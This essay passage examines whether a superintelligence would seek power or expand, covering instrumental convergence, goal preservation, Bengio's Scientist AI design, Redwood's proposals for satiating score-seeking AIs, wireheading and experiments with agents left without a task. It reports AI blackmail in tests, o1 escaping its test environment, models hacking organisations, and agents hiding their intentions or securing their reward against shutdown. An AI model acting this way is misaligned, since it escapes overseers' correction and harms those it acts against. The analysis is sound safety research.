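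Training does sometimes produce the wrong goal. Thorstad mentions a program that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks a system that has learned from nearly all human writing is less likely to make such mistakes. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to find a cure for cancer faster, and it said it would not. Its answer is weak evidence about what an AI would do. An early version of Claude could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong, but it still blackmailed someone in more than a fifth of the tests described earlier.

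Thorstad's objections apply more strongly to conquest than to expansion in general. He is happy to collect a salary, and a machine with his scruples could still mine an uninhabited asteroid if it needed the metal. Those scruples would limit where it expanded and what it took, but they wouldn't necessarily stop it from expanding.

Sharadin (2024) questions an earlier step in the argument by asking what it means for something to promote a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* he considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and argues that both weaken the case for alarming conclusions. The case of the backup sites avoids some of this difficulty because the goal, probabilities and costs are all known. Bostrom's thesis has to cover a wide range of goals without that information.

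### Whether an agent would keep its goal

Long-term expansion also seems to require a lasting goal. Bostrom expects agents to protect their final goals, for much the same reason that the AI that wanted titanium cubes would refuse to be rebuilt. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. They argue that it only requires agents to take suitable means to the goals they have. If the machine calculating π drops that goal at noon, it no longer has the goal afterwards, so it isn't failing to take the means to it. Choosing goals for good reasons is a different kind of rationality, which the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't cover.

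The argument works well against the idea that changing one's goals is always instrumentally irrational. But the machine decides whether to drop its goal while it still has that goal. At 11:59 it can compare a future in which it keeps calculating with one in which it stops, and it still prefers the first. Southan and his co-authors could answer that a goal need not include a preference about what happens after the agent gives it up. The traveller with the crossword may not mind losing interest in it at the station.

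The dispute then depends on what kind of preferences an AI has. A comment quoted with *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post about the paper, suggests that developers will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present values, because humans roughly do so and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that don't. Such an AI would have a reason to protect its goal. An AI without such preferences might still gather resources while its goal lasted, but it would have less reason to begin a million-year project.

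### How much of the argument survives

Instrumental convergence requires a goal and an agent that acts on it, but not emotions. None of the objections from Gallow, Thorstad, Tarsney or Southan's group depends on whether the machine feels anything. Feelings such as homesickness or pity for the people in its way could even make a machine less likely to expand.

If a superintelligence has an open-ended goal about the world, plans far ahead, needs few resources to expand and has nothing else that rules expansion out, it will have reason to keep expanding until the drawbacks of expanding further match the benefits. If it can nearly satisfy its goal, it may build a few backups and stop, unless further expansion takes almost no resources. Many other goals would give it reason to acquire some resources, just as most people need some money, but that doesn't amount to a reason to take over a galaxy.

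The theorems don't show how likely a real superintelligence is to meet these conditions. They assume its goals are chosen at random, whereas developers shape a system's goals through training, sometimes badly. A forecast therefore has to start from what developers are likely to build, which might be a system with only short-term goals or none at all.

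## How a superintelligence could lack a motive to expand

Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to seek resources to achieve their goals. The neuroscientist Edward Boyden worried instead that a very intelligent machine might do very little. In *The Singularity and the Fixed Point*, which MIT Technology Review published in 2009, he argued that people who expected machines to design ever more intelligent machines had forgotten about motivation. His example was Marvin, the robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who has an enormous mind but no big goal, and mostly sits around complaining. A real machine might reflect that even the sun will eventually die, see no point in inventing anything, and spend its time on video games. Boyden concluded that engineers would have to build in motivation along with intelligence, and make sure that each machine passed it on to the next.

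Boyden compared the two outcomes to repeating a calculation. If each machine is twice as capable as the last, capability goes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on without limit. Other calculations approach a fixed value. Starting from 2, repeatedly halving the number and adding 5 gives 6, 8, 9 and 9.5, which get closer and closer to 10. He feared that a society could similarly settle into a state where everyone watches videos for ever.

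Marvin is a poor example of an unfeeling machine, since he is miserable. The death of the sun would also give a machine a reason to give up only if it had certain goals. A machine that wanted to calculate digits of π this century could ignore it, and one that wanted to last forever would have a reason to leave the solar system. Still, Boyden was right that intelligence doesn't guarantee a motive. Whether a superintelligence had a motive to expand would depend on how people built, trained and used it.

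### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build an AI that understands the world but has no goals. He calls the design Scientist AI. Its core, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor returns 0.05.

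Bengio thinks that today's language models can pick up unwanted goals in two ways. They learn to imitate people, who have goals, and later training rewards their answers for pleasing the people who rate them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to avoid both:

1. Software sorts the training data. Measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that someone said something, such as "a blogger wrote that the bridge is unsafe".
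2. The Predictor learns to explain these records. The bridge may really be unsafe, so the Predictor also estimates the probability of that. It can learn why people boast or lie without learning to do so itself.
3. Training compares the Predictor's probabilities with a fixed set of data. It never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses an answer. Bengio's group calls this *consequence-invariance*.
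4. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how much the release would add to the risk of harm. If the risk is too high, the system gives no answer.

LawZero explains the third step with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly for Brazil. A Predictor that developers had rewarded for being right about later events might also learn to make its predictions come true. For the fourth step, LawZero imagines a user asking whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the recipe would work, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the user gets no answer.

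Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent chooses actions that teach it something, so it would have a use for more telescopes. More telescopes would improve the Predictor's answers too, but the Predictor doesn't choose actions or collect its own data, and training gives it no reason to start. This argument would still hold if the Predictor had feelings, as long as they didn't affect its answers.

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability of this is at most $C \times R$. If Predictors were generated at random and grouped by their error on the training data, $R$ would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

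The researchers expect $R$ to be tiny because the harms they consider would take many coordinated wrong answers. They expect $C$ to be small because nothing in the training points toward harm. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real system, and the proof is only as reliable as the two estimates. The researchers also concede that a network might contain a goal-seeking process that never appears in its stated reasoning. The paper specifies what the sorting software must do but doesn't provide it.

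Developers could undo the design by keeping whichever version of the Predictor made them the most money, since that would select Predictors for their effects on the world. They could also attach the Predictor to a program that acts, such as a short one that uses it to find which of a thousand plans would probably yield the most computers and then carries out that plan. The combined system would expand even though the Predictor itself still had no motives.

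LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the safety argument doesn't cover larger agents built on the Predictor, and says LawZero is researching such agents. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guard that blocks harmful actions by other companies' models. At the end of 2026, Scientist AI was a detailed design supported by a formal argument, but it had not yet been shown to match the best models.

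### Goals that are easy to meet

A superintelligence might have goals that require few resources. For example, training could produce an AI that cares only about scoring well on its current task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that people could satisfy many AIs of this kind while giving up little or nothing. It contrasts them with *schemers*, whose aims would require control of all the world's resources. Copies of a score-seeking AI would also have less reason to conspire, because each would care about its own score.

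Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving such an AI what it wants as long as nobody catches it doing anything dangerous. The AI would then have less to gain by taking power from its developers.

Satisfying an AI with a small amount of resources could fail if the AI also had even a slight interest in long-term power, a complication that Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers. Suppose an AI gives its score a weight of 0.99 and power a weight of 0.01. If it behaves, it gets a full score and no power, which is worth 0.99. If it could take power without any risk, it would do so, because it would still get a full score and the power would raise the total to 1. But if the attempt had a 2% chance of leaving the AI with nothing, it would be worth only 0.98 on average, and the AI would behave. The approach therefore works best while the AI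 has a real chance of getting caught, which may be hard to arrange for a superintelligence.

Designers could also put a time limit on a goal. An agent that cared only about what happened before midnight would have no reason to launch a probe that took 10,000 years to arrive. But people want projects that last longer than a day, and they can carry them out by setting one short task after another, just as a bishop could build a cathedral with labourers who signed on each morning and never thought about the next day.

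### Goals that count expansion as a cost

An agent with an open-ended goal might still stay small if its goal included a penalty for growing. Suppose a machine that calculates π gains one point for each new computer, but also loses two points for each one after the tenth. It will stop at ten, even if more computers are free. The π machine differs from the agent that stopped after building one extra backup site, because it could still calculate more digits with an eleventh computer.

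If the penalty covers only computers that the machine owns, the machine can avoid it by renting computers, persuading a university to run its program, or building a second machine without the penalty. The designers could close these loopholes by extending the penalty to every computer in the world that works on π, but the machine would then have a reason to stop other people from calculating π, and it might need a lot of power to do so.

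A fixed penalty can also become too small. If a better algorithm made each computer worth 3, the machine would start buying again. A flat prohibition avoids this problem. *OpenLife* (2026) quotes one from the default instructions of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, which forbid "self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". But a model may not follow its instructions reliably, and whoever runs the agent can delete the prohibition.

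### An agent that wants only its reward

An agent that cared only about its reward signal might set it to the maximum and leave it there, like the imaginary agents that Ring and Orseau studied. AI researchers call this *wireheading*. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the word to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. Wireheading means interfering with the measurement of reward. A coding agent that edits the file that stores its reward is wireheading, while one that writes a trick to pass a badly designed test is exploiting a loophole.

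A superintelligence that had set its reward to the maximum could still have a motive to expand, because people could notice and set the reward back. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, compares the agent to a grizzly bear that performs tricks for fish until it realises it can just take the fish. The paper argues that a clever agent would hide its intentions until it had enough power to secure its reward for good. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that securing the reward could plausibly require control of all existing infrastructure.

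The value of protection to the agent depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose its reward is 1 at every step and there is a 1% chance after each step that people will permanently end the arrangement. With the discount factor $\gamma$ from before, its expected total reward is $1/(1-0.99\gamma)$. Removing the risk would raise this to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Total with the risk | Total without the risk |
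|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the present step counts) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 |

The far-sighted agent would gain about ten times as much reward by making itself safe, so it would have a strong reason to seek power. The most short-sighted agent would gain nothing from making itself safe. An AI that cares only about the reward for its current action is therefore much less worrying than one that wants to be rewarded until the end of time. The agent might also want its reward to be the largest number possible instead of a fixed maximum, in which case it would need more and more memory to store that number.

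*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* proposes a further safeguard for agents that are unsure what their reward depends on. Such an agent might suspect that seizing the reward keyboard would bring a huge reward, but also that reward might come only from pleasing its operators. A sufficiently pessimistic agent assumes each plan will earn the lowest reward predicted by any explanation it takes seriously, so it would expect little from seizing the keyboard. The paper presents this argument as plausible but not conclusive.

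### Systems that wait for input

Boudry claims that AI systems would sit there impassively if nobody asked them for anything, and quotes the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan in support. In the passage, from the magazine *Persuasion*, Kaplan sees no reason to think a superintelligence would do anything but "sit there waiting for some input from us".

They are right about a bare language model, which computes only when it receives text, much as the patients with loss of psychic self-activation acted only when someone prompted them. But a few lines of code can keep prompting a model indefinitely, and whether it tries to expand then depends on how it responds to those prompts.

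Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien in Vienna, tried this with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, describes the procedure:

1. Each model learned from its instructions that it had no external task and could do what it wanted.
2. It could save notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. It had no other way to affect anything outside the experiment.
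3. It finished each cycle with a private note to itself.
4. The program immediately started it again with that note and its earlier history.

Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles each time. He sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
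| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one run, o3 started by recalling what it knew about ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with scent, and o3 had the idea of adding a second scent to mark bad ones. It turned this into an algorithm and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run code, so it worked through the program mentally and found four mistakes. Gemini predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes instead and then designed a better experiment. Opus thought about whether it stayed the same from one cycle to the next, like a ship whose planks are gradually replaced.

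This is a lot of activity for systems without a task, but the experiment can't show that they would have started anything by themselves. The program forced each new cycle, and the models couldn't end the run. Szeider's instructions also described each model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore, so a model that was only following instructions would have explored. The stability of the patterns is also less impressive than it sounds, because there were only three runs per model and Szeider set the models to choose their words with little randomness.

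None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. They could at least have asked the operator, so this is slight evidence against a spontaneous urge to expand. But ten cycles is a short time, and the agents had no money, computers or internet access they could have used to acquire anything.

Some of them also reported feelings, such as an "internal pull" to reread their notes. Szeider's later paper, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (2026), gives a reason to be careful with such reports. Szeider gave four models an impossible task and asked them to rate how unpleasant it was from 1 to 7. A tool that only added text claiming to restore their equilibrium lowered the ratings by an average of 1.17 points.

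No exact replication of the 2025 experiment seems to exist, but models showed different amounts of activity in several related studies. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, put ten mostly small or older models into simulated workplaces, such as a hospital planning its staffing. They ran 1,800 trials with open instructions such as "Do what you want." The models read the workplace records in about 97% of these trials, but in 80% they wrote nothing and kept going, mostly reading, until they ran out of turns or time. In about a third, the model said it needed an instruction. When the researchers asked for a short summary instead, the models produced something in 86% of trials. These results are much closer to what Boudry would expect, but the models couldn't message a user, and some might have asked for work if they could.

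In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) saw far more initiative from a stronger model. They put 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no task. The agents climbed hills, built towers and went bowling with a rock. One spelled its name in blocks. Six discovered that throwing a block in mid-jump sent it much higher, which the researchers hadn't known was possible. But the researchers had given these agents a file describing them as curious and easily bored, and a program prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. Some agents still rested, including one that sat on the edge of a galaxy it had made from blocks and answered each prompt with only a full stop.

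Informal experiments suggest that a model's training strongly affects what it does without a task. In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Ou (2026) repeatedly gave coding agents an empty computer and let them choose their own goals. Claude always built the Game of Life, a simulation of simple cells that live and die, and OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do list. After 42 rounds, both programs were a mess. In *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?*, Strix, an AI system, reports that the small model GPT-4o-mini, told to follow its curiosity, kept listing things it could explore and rarely chose one. Strix's tests were small.

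Together, these experiments suggest that a model run in a loop with a loose instruction may do a great deal or almost nothing, depending on its training and setup. They don't show a hidden drive that appears whenever people leave a model alone. None of them gave a leading model of late 2026 both plenty of time and a real opportunity to gain resources.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Even if every model waited for input, people would have good reasons to supply it automatically. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, years before AI agents were common. A *tool AI* only calculates or advises, and people approve and carry out every action, while an *agent AI* acts on its own. Gwern argued that agents would be worth more because they don't have to wait for people. A tool that drafts a reply to every customer, for example, still needs someone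 to read and send thousands of replies.

Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they could learn to choose what to do and how to learn. That part of the argument is less certain, because language models got much of their ability from predicting fixed collections of text, which is closer to how Gwern's tools work. But developers then trained them to act, so the most useful systems now combine prediction with training to act.

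*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might itself recommend that it be made an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan that uses the resources they have, those resources include the tool. It may be cleverer and faster than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to let it run things. The tool could give this advice without wanting power, just by answering the question well.

Events have supported the economic argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, points out that AI companies are making their models more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. Some systems can now work without a user present. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts work when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. After an automatic message reports the absence, the agent chooses tasks from built-in routines.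 Its developers let it inspect files, make tools and do reversible maintenance, but not spend money or publish anything.

The researchers followed six of the agents in *OpenLife* in an online chat, where messages that the agents started themselves gradually outnumbered their replies to people and to each other. When the researchers limited each agent to $15 a day, the total number of messages fell, but the share that the agents started stayed high. Each of these systems is still responding to input, as Kaplan could point out, since a timer or a program sets it going. But that no longer gives much reassurance, because nobody has to ask for anything in particular.

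### Having no motive and having an effect

A system with no motive of its own could still expand because someone told it to. If the owner of a passive superintelligence asked it to make her company as large as possible, it might buy land, build data centres and run thousands of copies of itself. It could do all this without caring whether it succeeded, and stop as soon as she cancelled the order. Until she did, it would cause its neighbours the same problems as a machine that wanted to expand.

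Even if the owner doesn't ask for growth, an assigned task can lead a system to acquire access that nobody meant it to have, for the instrumental reasons that Bostrom described. *Aren't AIs just tools?* reports that OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a test that didn't work. Be Giant reports that more recent models have escaped from their test environments and hacked other organisations. A reader replying to Boudry cites an attack of this kind on the AI company Hugging Face, and argues that it required only competence at pursuing a task, not malice.

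Such a system might be easier to stop than one with lasting goals of its own, because it would have no reason to resist once the task was over. But during the task, being switched off would still prevent it from finishing. A system without motives would also have no motive to refuse a bad order. LawZero admits that its Predictor can judge whether an action would violate a moral principle but doesn't care about the principle. So the design needs a separate rule for withholding dangerous answers, and it matters who sets the level of risk at which the rule applies.
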